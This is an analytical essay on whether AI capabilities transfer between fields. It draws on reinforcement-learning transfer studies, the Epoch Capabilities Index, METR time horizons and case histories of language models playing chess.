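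The researchers also tested whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They gave the original and trained models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. On AIME problems, the original 7B model caught up with the version trained on all six fields when each had 64 attempts, so the training had mostly made success more reliable. On freshly generated Zebra puzzles, the trained version solved problems that the original could not, even with many attempts. The trained 32B model also kept its lead on AIME, so reinforcement learning may add some ability in mathematics too.

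Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found much less transfer with similar materials. They trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights on more than 50,000 mathematics problems from Cheng and colleagues' collection. The models improved on other mathematics tests, from grade-school problems to AIME, but only marginally on programming and science, and the larger models got worse at Zebra puzzles.

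Larger models did learn mathematics more efficiently. Tan and colleagues describe the share of test problems that a model fails, *L*, with the formula

log *L* = −*k*(*N*) · log *X* + *E*(*N*), where *k*(*N*) = *K* / (1 + *N*₀/*N*)

*N* is the number of weights, *X* is the amount of training data or computing power, and *E*(*N*) sets the starting level. *K* and *N*₀ are constants fitted to the results. The learning rate *k* rises with model size but levels off towards *K*, and the gains shrink noticeably beyond 32 billion weights. If *k* were 0.1, for example, increasing *X* tenfold would cut the failure rate by about a fifth. However, the larger models learned faster only in mathematics, which is some evidence against transfer growing with size alone.

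The two studies may disagree because they trained for different lengths of time and chose which version of the model to keep differently. Cheng and colleagues used far fewer problems, tested the model every ten steps and kept the version with the best average across all tasks, including those from other fields. This favours versions that transfer well. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that a small model's results in other fields worsened as it trained longer on mathematics. It had gained 1.74 points in mathematics and lost 0.31 elsewhere after 100 steps, and had gained 4.72 and lost 1.47 after 1,200.

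Training on harder problems can have a similar effect. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a mixed set of mathematics problems with mostly difficult ones, the model scored 5.9 points higher on AIME but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Scores on harder tests outside mathematics fell little or even rose. A developer who wants a model to be as good as possible at mathematics may therefore choose training that makes it worse at easy tasks in other fields.

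### Law, medicine and finance

Hu and colleagues' main study is closer to professional work, though it still uses exam-style questions. They compared each of 18 open models trained by reinforcement learning with the model it was built from. The 16 tests covered mathematics, programming and what the paper calls knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medicine, law, finance and checking statements against tables. On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the fields they had trained on and lost 3.19 points in other fields. Those trained on mathematics, programming or both gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in programming, but lost 0.27 in knowledge-intensive reasoning.

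The models varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 got worse even in their own fields, and three models lost more than 20 points each in other fields. The models' developers also used different data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on one field.

In a controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-weight model, each on 40,000 problems from a different field (mathematics, programming or knowledge-intensive subjects). None of the copies made a statistically significant gain outside its own field. The mathematics copy gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 elsewhere. But when they repeated the mathematics training with a model from Meta's Llama family, it gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 elsewhere, both statistically significant. These results suggest that transfer is weak but not absent.

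The mathematics copy's losses also look less general when the tests are considered individually. It improved on several programming tests, and its score on legal questions hardly changed (58.6% before and 58.5% after). It lost most on the finance test, falling from 52.0% to 44.7%. But all three copies did worse on that test, and the one trained on knowledge-intensive subjects fell furthest, to 41.4%, so something other than mathematics must have contributed to the drop.

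The knowledge copy learned something, since its average reward rose by 71% during training, but it did worse on the knowledge-intensive tests as a whole. The transfer ratio is meaningless here because direct training produced no gain to divide by. The more basic problem is that a model can practise in a field and still not improve at other tasks in it.

Li and colleagues found the same thing in fields that sound much narrower. Training on one kind of logic grid left the base model slightly worse at knights-and-knaves puzzles. Training on 10,000 ordinary mathematics problems left it unable to play Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Training directly on Countdown raised its score from about 1% to 77%. Toner asked how wide a set of training examples would have to be to cover a kind of work. In these experiments, a set drawn from one kind of logic puzzle was too narrow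 to cover logic puzzles in general.

Hu and colleagues attribute transfer to how similar the reasoning is that different tasks require. They had one language model solve 1,470 test problems and another label each step of the solutions by type, such as planning, calculating or checking. They measured how much the mix of steps differed between fields, with zero meaning no difference. Mathematics and programming differed by 0.18, mathematics and knowledge-intensive work by 0.29, and programming and knowledge-intensive work by 0.69.

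Similarity can't fully explain these results, because this measure is the same in both directions but transfer was not. Training on knowledge-intensive subjects improved mathematics, but training on mathematics did not improve knowledge-intensive work. Hu and colleagues suggest that less structured reasoning includes the skills of structured reasoning. A simpler explanation, based on Cheng and colleagues' account, is that mathematics improves after many kinds of training because the model already has so much mathematics to draw on.

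### Ability or answer format

Some of the largest effects in these studies probably come from changes in how models present their answers. After training on mathematics and programming, one of Hu and colleagues' 18 models fell from 64.2% to 7.1% at judging whether statements about tables were true or false. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped answering in a form the grader could read, rather than lost the ability to understand tables.

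The same problem can create false gains. Before reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-weight programming model in the study solved 0.5% of MBPP, another set of short programming exercises, while the 3-billion-weight version solved 67.3%. The larger model is very unlikely to have been that much worse at programming, but its score of 76.8% after training counts as a gain of 76.3 points. Without this model and the 14-billion-weight version, which also started near zero on many tests, the remaining 16 models show no average gain even in the fields they were trained in.

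Li and colleagues tested the effect of format by changing the template, the standard wording placed around each question. They trained a model on knights-and-knaves puzzles with one template, then tested it on mathematics problems. It scored 73.2% with the training template and 1.8% with Qwen's usual one. Changing the template can therefore affect scores more than any transfer effect in their study.

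Format may also explain part of the harm that mathematics training did to programming. A real loss of programming skill should have lowered scores on both programming benchmarks, but after training on one set of mathematics problems, the base model's HumanEval score rose from 70.1% to 82.0% while its MBPP score fell from 64.8% to 39.2%.

Results also depend on the starting model. A base model has had only pretraining, while an instruction-tuned model has also learned from examples to follow users' instructions. Li and colleagues' base model scored 0.27% on Zebra puzzles, while the instruction-tuned version scored 31.5% before it had trained on any puzzles. Training on programming alone raised the base model's score to 31.2%, so it may mainly have learned to give its answers in the required form. The transfer ratio from mathematics to puzzles is 0.13 for the instruction-tuned model, half that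 for the base model.

Instruction tuning doesn't always reduce measured transfer, though. Training on programming lowered the base model's score on a standard mathematics test from 56.4% to 50.8%, but raised the instruction-tuned model's score from 69.0% to 72.0%. Li and colleagues found that the base model had used the rigid format of programming answers in other fields, where the grader couldn't extract the result.

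Fine-tuning on narrow examples can damage a model's general abilities. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the same 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model on mathematics, using either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The versions trained by reinforcement learning did well in other fields, while the fine-tuned versions often lost general abilities. Fine-tuning had also changed the model's output more, which makes sense because it trains a model to imitate someone else's solutions, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens some of the model's own. This fits with Li and colleagues' finding that broad instruction tuning is good preparation for reinforcement learning.

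### Learning to use a tool

The clearest positive result comes from teaching a model a way of working. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models only on mathematics problems and let them write and run Python code as they worked. The training rewarded correct answers and correctly formatted tool calls. They then tested the models on graduate-level science questions, problems that require applying theorems, and WebInstruct, a collection of questions in subjects from physics to philosophy.

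The 7B model's average on these three tests rose from 44.7% to 53.2%, and the 32B model's from 51.8% to 62.0%. Nobody trained a copy directly on the target subjects, so a transfer ratio can't be calculated. Giving the 7B model access to Python without the training lowered its average to 38.7%. The model therefore had to learn when to use code and how to use the results, and it could apply that skill to problems in chemical equilibrium as well as number theory.

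This is a small example of the kind of transfer Greenblatt expects, in which a model learns a method instead of facts about one field. But many of the test questions involve calculation, so a Python interpreter helps with them much more than it would with drafting a contract. The starting scores may also understate the models' ability. Before training, the 32B model did worse than the 7B model on a standard mathematics test, which again suggests trouble with answer format.

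The transfer also depended on the reward used in training. When Chen and colleagues replaced their two-part reward with a simpler one, the 7B model kept most of its gain in mathematics, scoring 37.5% on the 2024 AIME problems compared with 3.2% for the original model. But it lost its gain on WebInstruct, where it scored 60.2%, about the same as the original. A developer who looked only at mathematics scores would not have noticed how much generality was lost.

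### Training on several fields at once

Developers can prevent much negative transfer by also training the model on the field that would otherwise suffer. When Li and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and puzzles together, its programming score fell from 67.5% to 44.9%. Adding programming problems to the mix kept the programming score high and produced the best overall average in the study, 56.6%. However, the model trained on all three fields scored 49.7% on puzzles, compared with 62.0% after training on puzzles alone. Cheng and colleagues trained a model on six fields, and it did about as well on each test as a model trained only on that test's field, and sometimes better.

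This protection requires practice problems and a grader for every field in which the model might get worse. Developers may lack both for tasks such as writing good prose, where declines are also hard to notice. Users have complained that GPT-6.2 Astra writes worse than earlier models, which would fit this pattern, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its technical training was the cause.

For the future of capability gaps, it matters more whether training on a mixture of fields also helps with work outside those fields. Cheng and colleagues trained 7B and 32B models on their full collection of 92,000 problems and compared them with models that other teams had trained from the same starting points on narrower data. Two of the tests were from outside the six fields. One measures how well a model follows precise instructions, and the other, LiveBench, covers a range of subjects.

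At the 7B size, the broadly trained model scored below the best of the more narrowly trained models on both tests. At 32B, it was about level on instruction following (55.5% against 55.3%) and ahead on LiveBench (34.3% against 28.8%). Broad training might therefore help more in larger models, which would support the learning-to-learn argument. But two tests are weak evidence, and LiveBench includes mathematics and programming, which were part of the broad training.

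### Transfer as a saving in practice

Even when the transfer ratio is zero, training on A might greatly reduce the practice a model needs to learn B, as may have happened with Deep Research. Experiments that test B immediately after training on A miss this benefit.

An older line of research measured transfer as a saving of this kind. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained models on English text and then trained them to predict Python code. They compared each one with a model of the same size that had started from scratch, and asked how much extra Python the newcomer would need to predict code equally well. They called this amount the effective data transferred, *D*ₜ, and found that it followed

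*D*ₜ = *k* · (*D*f)^α · *N*^β

*D*f is the amount of Python that the pretrained model received, *N* is the number of weights and *k* is a constant. For English to Python, α was about 0.18 and β about 0.38, so the benefit from English pretraining grew about 2.4 times with a model ten times larger, but only about 1.5 times with ten times as much Python. As the amount of Python increased, English pretraining replaced a smaller share of the Python data the model needed.

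When the pretraining data also included code in other programming languages, *k* was about eleven times larger but α fell to about 0.10. Pretraining on related material therefore helped most when data for the target field were scarce, as they usually are in specialised work.

The formula describes text prediction by models that were small by today's standards, so its numbers don't apply to reinforcement learning. It is consistent with Tan and colleagues' finding that transfer did not grow with model size, because they tested models in other fields without first training them there. A modern version of the experiment would train models on field A, then on increasing amounts of field B, and measure how many fewer practice tasks in B they needed because of the training on A.

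### From small open models to frontier models

These experiments are good evidence that training a model on mathematics does not automatically make it a general reasoner. They also show that better scores in programming or science are weak evidence of wide transfer, because many kinds of training raise those scores. Logic grids, tables and legal questions are stricter tests.

These experiments are much weaker evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. The controlled experiments mostly used Qwen models, which improve at mathematics unusually easily. Many started from base models that had trouble with answer formats, whereas commercial models have already been through broad post-training. Training a frontier model on geometry is unlikely to make it worse at answering true-or-false questions, so negative transfer may be rarer or harder to detect in frontier models.

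Model size seems to make little difference to transfer within the range researchers have tested. Tan and colleagues saw no increase in transfer as models grew to 72 billion weights, and Cheng and colleagues saw similar patterns at 7 billion and 32 billion. Chen and colleagues' gains from tool use were slightly larger in the larger model. These results don't suggest that transfer would suddenly improve in even larger models, but they can't rule it out.

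The training's lack of variety is a more serious limitation. Greenblatt's argument is about models that face thousands of unfamiliar situations and have to learn how each one works. A model that solves 40,000 mathematics problems has little need to learn how to do this, because the same methods work on nearly all of them. Even Cheng and colleagues' six fields consist mostly of self-contained questions whose answers a computer can check. None of the six reinforcement learning studies requires a model to learn a firm's unwritten rules or recover from a mistake it made a week earlier.

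A more informative experiment would give several models the same total amount of training, spread over one, ten, a hundred or a thousand kinds of environment. Researchers would then measure how much practice each model needed to become competent at work unlike any of these. If the required practice kept falling as variety increased, the case for transfer would be much stronger. If it levelled off after a few dozen kinds, developers would have to keep training for each field separately. Only a few companies have enough environments to run this experiment at frontier scale, so outsiders mostly have to compare the models those companies release.

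## Comparisons across models: do abilities improve together?

Models that score well in one field usually score well in others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two programming tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

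Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged four to twelve, those with bigger shoes know more words because they are older. Similarly, almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019, and Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations. Comparing only models released within the same few months would be a stricter test, but these models differ little, so errors in the scores matter more. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, warns that such rankings contain a lot of measurement noise.

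### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others, so Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It links the benchmarks through models tested on more than one. If one model was tested on benchmarks X and Y and another on Y and Z, their results on Y help to place X and Z on the same scale. Epoch AI can then compare models from different years even when they have few benchmarks in common.

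Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI chooses the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *α* were 0.1, a model 10 points above that difficulty should score 73%, and one 20 points above it should score 88%. The scale has no natural zero, so only the differences between models are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

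The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a single capability value for each model across all fields, so it would fit benchmark scores badly if models were strong in very different fields. Epoch finds that it fits very well, although a highly specialised model can have a low ECI and still be excellent in its own field.

A good fit doesn't mean that capability gaps are small. The difficulty values come from AI models' scores, not people's, so the index describes how models differ from one another and can't reveal a weakness they all share. Suppose that ten models score between 60% and 95% in algebra and between 5% and 20% in bookkeeping, and rank in the same order in both. The formula would fit both sets of scores by giving bookkeeping a high difficulty, even though every model would be bad at bookkeeping.

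Epoch also publishes versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It scales each version to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so it warns against using them to judge which field is improving fastest. The scaling also explains any parallel rise in mathematics and software. The versions can show whether a particular company's models are better in one field than their general level would suggest.

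### A general factor and a Claude factor

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. A model with many abilities might therefore lack general intelligence in this sense, for instance if its developer had built each one separately.

Krakauer treats models as test-takers and analyses their scores with principal component analysis. This method combines the test scores into one weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

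In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied the same method to the data behind the ECI. The first component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar across science, programming and mathematics benchmarks, so a model with a high value on this component was better at nearly everything. However, many scores were missing, and Epoch estimated each one from the five most similar models. This may make the models look more alike than they are, because an estimated score can't reveal an unusual strength.

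The second component was much smaller, and barely distinguishable from what random data would produce. It rose with scores on office tasks and computer use, and fell with scores on video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all from Anthropic, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The other components looked like noise.

Epoch takes the Claude component as a bit of evidence that different fields need separate work, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better in software than their general ECI would predict and worse in mathematics. But the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within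 one point of their general level. This could be because Anthropic started to train harder on mathematics or because skill from programming began to carry over.

The number of factors also depends on which models and tests the analyst includes. One 2023 analysis found a single general factor, while another found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling).

### Time horizons in different fields

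Time horizons can reveal the shared weaknesses that the ECI misses, because they compare models with people. METR's main series covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR also compared other fields in 2025, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports similar exponential trends in those fields, at different levels.

Preliminary figures from that comparison put the 50% time horizon for software at about an hour and a half, doubling every four to seven months. Horizons for mathematics contests, science questions, video questions and Tesla's self-driving software were roughly as long. But the horizon for operating a computer through its screen was around a minute, about 100 times shorter.

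Fields at about the same level in 2025 were improving at very different speeds. The horizon for mathematics contests had grown about 50-fold in a year, doubling roughly every two months. Tesla's driving horizon had grown only 6-fold in three years, doubling about every 14 months. At those rates the two horizons would have been far apart a year later, so their similar levels in 2025 were partly a coincidence of timing.

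Some of these figures are weaker than others. Video length is a poor measure of how hard a question is, because a person can answer a question about an hour-long film in a few minutes by skipping through it, and models did about as well on long videos as on short ones. The self-driving figures use data from Tesla, which is not the leader in the field, because its competitor Waymo publishes less suitable data. The figures also don't cover law, accounting or sales, where many of the gaps that matter to employers are.

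The very short horizon for computer use has more than one possible cause. The benchmark behind it, OSWorld, consists of simple tasks such as changing a setting. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that people completed about 73% of them, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems completed a little over 40%. Models might have lost track of the task, or they might have planned well but misread the screen and missed the button. If the problem was mostly vision and mouse control, what looked like separate gaps in using bookkeeping software, travel sites and everything else that needs clicking could have had the same cause, and better training in those two skills would have helped with all of them.

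METR still expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The comparison has also become harder to update because models are approaching the upper limit of what METR's software tasks can measure. METR could only say that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is near that limit. Even in software, METR compares models with a new hire or outside contractor who knows little about the project, which is an easier standard to meet than an experienced employee.

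### Tasks that a model can check for itself

Abilities also differ widely within software. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Greenblatt estimates that the 50% time horizon is around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks for software tasks that take little effort and few resources to check and need few new ideas, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. He had expected about 4 times, and he thinks a figure well above 100 is plausible.

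METR's time horizon for Opus 4.6, the strongest public Claude model at the time, was about 12 hours. Twenty times that is 240 hours, or six working weeks. Greenblatt's own range for the best public models was a month to several years, assuming an AI budget similar to the cost of people doing the same work. The horizon at 90% reliability was much shorter.

He based this partly on his own trials. He gave AI agents two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of work, with guidance that took him an hour or two to write. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. In one project they matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, though with bugs, missing features and poor code. He also gave them an AI research task, which was to improve something experts had already optimised. They made only a few days' to just over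 a week's progress on it, mainly because they were bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them. These are one researcher's judgments of a few projects he doesn't identify, but the difference in progress is large.

Greenblatt gives two reasons why it helps so much when work is easy to check. Developers can use the checks as rewards in training and to measure whether a new training method works. The model can also use them while it works. For example, it can write tests for a program, run them, fix what fails and repeat, perhaps thousands of times. A bad decision does little lasting damage because a failed test soon exposes it.

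He separates these effects by imagining three groups of tasks: those the model can check for itself, those developers can check during training but the model can't easily check while working, and those that are hard for anyone to check. He thinks performance drops much more from the first group to the second than from the second to the third. If so, self-checking during the work explains more of the 20-fold difference than training does.

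Several hundred practice months with a grader would improve the bookkeeping model, but it might still do badly at a real firm, where it gets no feedback when an invoice is in the wrong account. It can check its own work when it reconciles the books with a bank statement, because the totals have to match and it can keep looking until they do. Some gaps may therefore narrow without any new training when a firm gives the model better ways to check its work.

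Critics of the estimate questioned whether such projects are really long. They argued that a large team could rebuild a program by taking one failing test at a time and comparing their version with the original, even if each person spent only a few days on the project. By that standard, the relevant horizon may be a few days or a week, and the result is weak evidence about work that can't be split up this way. Greenblatt agreed that this was reasonably likely. He replied that he had assumed a limited budget, not an endless supply of AI labour, and that a model with a one-week horizon in this sense could still speed up AI research considerably.

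He thinks models' taste and judgment (making good decisions when the answer isn't obvious) are quite bad in many fields and are improving substantially more slowly than models' general ability to carry out tasks. His tentative explanation is that taste comes from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and doesn't transfer well between fields at present. If so, taste outside heavily trained fields would improve only as fast as pretraining, which he guesses is two to three times slower than AI progress overall. He expected unusually fast pretraining progress in 2026, which could narrow the difference.

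Poor transfer of taste is a problem for the learning-to-learn argument that Greenblatt made four months later, but does not refute it. A new employee can learn a company's systems within weeks and still need years to develop good judgment about its customers. Similarly, a model trained in thousands of environments might quickly become useful in an unfamiliar job but take a long time to get good at the job's hardest decisions.

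### One curve or several

Anthropic sees less of a divide. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claimed that every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality, "has so far followed the same curve". Its measures range from easily checked work to judgment:

| Anthropic's measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI training code run faster | about 3 times as fast (May 2025) | about 52 times as fast (April 2026) |
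| Success on the most open-ended programming tasks | about 26% (November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Choosing a better next research step than a person did | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

All three measures rose, but that doesn't show they follow the same curve. They are a speed ratio, a success rate and a rate of winning comparisons, so a 13-point gain on one can't be compared with a 17-fold gain on another. Claude also judged the open-ended tasks and the research steps. For the research steps, Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when the person had taken a detour, which made the person easier to beat than a researcher on an ordinary day. Anthropic acknowledges this and says that large gaps remain in choosing goals.

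Anthropic argues that research taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. These precedents are useful because neither skill is easy to grade automatically. But models may have learned both skills in pretraining, which exposes them to jokes and riddles.

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, considers it a common mistake in AI forecasting to assume that capabilities arrive together. Like Toner, he credits the recent leaps in AI to automatic grading, which lets models learn by trial and error. To learn to run a café profitably this way, a model would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. On this view, skills that are hard to check lag behind mathematics and programming.

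*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2025) gives Ord's reasons for expecting this. He compares how much information a model can receive from pretraining and from reinforcement learning, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In late pretraining, a model receives roughly 3 bits from each token (a word or part of a word) it predicts. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grade, it receives at most one bit for a whole attempt. If the attempt is 10,000 tokens long, pretraining offers about 30,000 times as much information per token, and if it is a million tokens long, about 3 million times as much.

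Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning still works so well because it makes models strong but narrow. Learning one game usually interfered with learning another when DeepMind trained systems on Atari games. When progress came mainly from pretraining, a model that scored better on one benchmark had usually improved in untested areas too, but Ord expects this link to weaken as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

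He cautions that the figures are upper limits, that graders can give partial credit, and that much of the information in internet text is worthless to users. A lesson's usefulness also doesn't depend on its size. Learning to check an answer before submitting it may take very few bits and help in hundreds of fields. Similarly, the small Qwen models that learned to use Python on mathematics problems did better at science.

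Anthropic's figures don't contradict Ord, because they all come from programming and AI research, which Anthropic has strong reasons to train for. Those reasons also apply to open-ended programming, even though it is harder to grade than a speed test. Evidence against Ord would have to come from fields where work is hard to check and that developers have neglected.

How much the disagreement matters depends on whether models improve as fast in their weaker fields as in their stronger ones. Suppose their time horizon is 20 times shorter on some hard-to-check kind of work than on programming. It would have to double 4.3 times to match today's programming horizon. At Anthropic's rate of one doubling every four months, that takes about 17 months. If progress on the hard-to-check work is two and a half times slower, it takes about 43 months. In the first case, models could reach a human standard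 in the weaker field fairly soon, even though their time horizon on programming would still be 20 times longer.

### Transfer or training on everything at once

Even if all abilities did rise together, that would not prove transfer. Epoch describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at very different tasks, so raising it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and each needs separate work, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look about the same in both worlds.

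A simple formula shows why scores alone can't settle the question. Let *a* and *b* be the amounts of training on fields A and B, and suppose that

gain on B = *t* · *a* + *d* · *b*

where *t* is the strength of transfer from A and *d* is the strength of direct training. If every developer trains half as much on B as on A, the gain is (*t* + *d*/2) · *a*. A world with no transfer, where *t* is 0 and *d* is 2, then produces exactly the same scores as a world with nothing but transfer, where *t* is 1 and *d* is 0. Adding a hundred more models wouldn't help unless some of their developers had divided the training differently.

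Larger models and better pretraining data also make it harder to tell whether transfer explains why abilities improve together. A new model may have been trained on more text about both mathematics and bookkeeping than the old one, and so improve at both without any skill transferring between them.

Epoch thinks there is surely some generalisation. It considers the heavy spending on RL environments for particular industries stronger evidence for the contingent world than the Claude component, though this evidence is still indirect. In a fully contingent world, developers would have to pay for each percentage point on each benchmark, but their progress would look general from outside for as long as they had the money to continue.

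To tell whether gaps close through transfer or through domain-specific training, researchers could test models on something unusual that none of them had trained on, and see whether the scores follow the general factor. Epoch suggests this, but secrecy about training data makes it hard to tell what is unusual for a model. People also pay more attention to new benchmarks when the top models fail them, which makes models look narrower than they are. Researchers could reduce this bias by choosing a set of tests in advance and publishing every result.

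Training records would be more informative. Suppose a company bought its first accounting environments in March 2026. If its models' accounting scores had climbed steadily for the year before, transfer or pretraining must have been responsible for that rise. If the scores had been flat and then jumped, the new environments would be the likely cause. A company could get a cleaner answer by training two copies of a model identically, except that only one saw the accounting tasks. The difference between their scores would measure the effect of direct training, and any improvement they shared would come from everything else.

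Without such records, outsiders could still learn something from the companies' different priorities. Among models released in the same few months, they could check whether those that lead in programming also lead in skills that no developer has much reason to train, such as refereeing an obscure board game or following the filing rules of a small archive. If a lead in programming did not predict performance on these skills, the case for broad transfer would be much weaker.

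## Case histories of gaps that closed and gaps that lasted

AI companies rarely publish the training records that would show why a gap closed. Case histories can partly make up for this, because developers occasionally say what they trained on and rival companies sometimes make different choices at the same time, both of which happened with chess.

### Chess

Chess players measure their strength with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. A player rated *R* who meets an opponent rated *R*ᵢ should on average score

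*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵢ − *R*)/400))

per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. A player who is 200 points stronger should therefore score about 0.76, and one who is 400 points stronger about 0.91.

The first general language models broke the rules too often to have a meaningful rating. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher (2023) collected 878 games by four OpenAI models. The oldest, text-davinci-003, made an illegal move in 72 of its 73 games. But gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, then newly released, played at about 1750, roughly the level of a good club player. It still produced an illegal move in 16% of its games against the chess program Stockfish. In most of those games, the "move" was "1-0", the notation for a win by White, and the model nearly always had the black pieces in a lost position. If these cases count as resignations, the rate falls to about 5%.

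Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, uses chess to explain where a model's abilities come from. He says GPT-4 was much better at chess than GPT-3.5, and he thinks the main cause was that somebody at OpenAI decided to add a lot of chess data to the pretraining set. The model therefore improved much more than it would have by default. Some people, he says, took the improvement for general progress.

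OpenAI confirmed part of this when it disclosed, in an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games written as lists of moves, limited to games with players rated 1800 or higher. That doesn't establish Karpathy's comparison, since GPT-3.5's data may have included chess too.

The 2023 results are also mixed on whether GPT-4 played chess better than GPT-3.5. *A chess game against GPT-4* reports that GPT-4 was much better, although at move 31 it suggested three illegal king moves in a row. But the best player Acher tested was a GPT-3.5 model. Carlini, a computer scientist who plays casually, found that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could beat him, while GPT-4 couldn't get through a full game without a few illegal moves.

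Acher's explanation is that training for conversation made the chat models worse at chess. The test format may matter as much. Acher gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct the heading of a world championship game and let it continue the list of moves, as in a recorded game, while the chat models received the moves as messages in a conversation. Under either explanation, chess skill did not follow general ability, because GPT-4 was better than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at most other things.

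A comparison between companies supports Karpathy better. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, observed that no company except OpenAI had yet released a model that played chess well, and he attributed this to OpenAI's chess data. Several rivals had nearly caught up with OpenAI in general ability by then, so their models should have played well too if chess skill came with general ability.

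Direct training can take a language model much further than any of these companies did. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a version of Meta's Llama, trained on chess, with an estimated rating of 2630, higher than about 90% of grandmasters. Language models can therefore learn the game, and the gap in general models lasted because their developers had little reason to close it.

### Chess again, with reasoning models

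Models improved at chess a second time in 2025 and 2026, but the cause is less clear. By then, companies were selling reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. Most of the non-reasoning models' failures came from not following the instructions for making a move.

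Kolasani and colleagues then had the best models play a chess engine with adjustable strength. OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, was rated about 758, only slightly above the average Chess.com player. They concluded that the models' strong reasoning transferred less well to chess than to other fields.

Their data also contain some evidence of transfer. When OpenAI's o4-mini went from the low to the medium reasoning setting, its rate of blunders, which they define as moves that lower the player's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points, fell from 11.2% to 4.2%. The share of turns on which it found the best move rose from 10.8% to 19.5%. Both settings use the same model, so a difference in chess data can't explain the improvement. Reasoning for longer helped, and OpenAI may have trained the model to do that mostly on other subjects, though the training could have included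 some chess problems.

Different tests give o3 very different chess ratings. Chessdom reported that o3 won a 2025 tournament on Kaggle, a platform for AI competitions, with an estimated human rating of 1686. That is more than 900 points above its rating from Kolasani and colleagues. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 900 points higher than an opponent should score over 99% of the points against them. The reasoning settings, opponents and rating scales may all have contributed to the difference. Kolasani and colleagues also withheld earlier moves, and the model had to request the board and the legal moves with separate commands.

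Google's models took the lead in 2026. In February, Kelly (2026) announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top chess ratings on Kaggle and had improved significantly on the Gemini 2.5 generation. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, describes their play as pattern recognition and intuition but doesn't say whether Google trained them on chess. In April, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1874 on another chess ranking.

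New positions are a stricter test than full games, because a model can't have seen them before. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 computer-generated positions, each with a single best move. In December 2025, no frontier model solved as many as 40% of them. Five players rated 1700 to 2400 each tried 20 of the puzzles and solved 40% to 75%, although their samples were slightly harder than the full set. This suggests that by the end of 2025 general models had passed the average online player but not strong club players.

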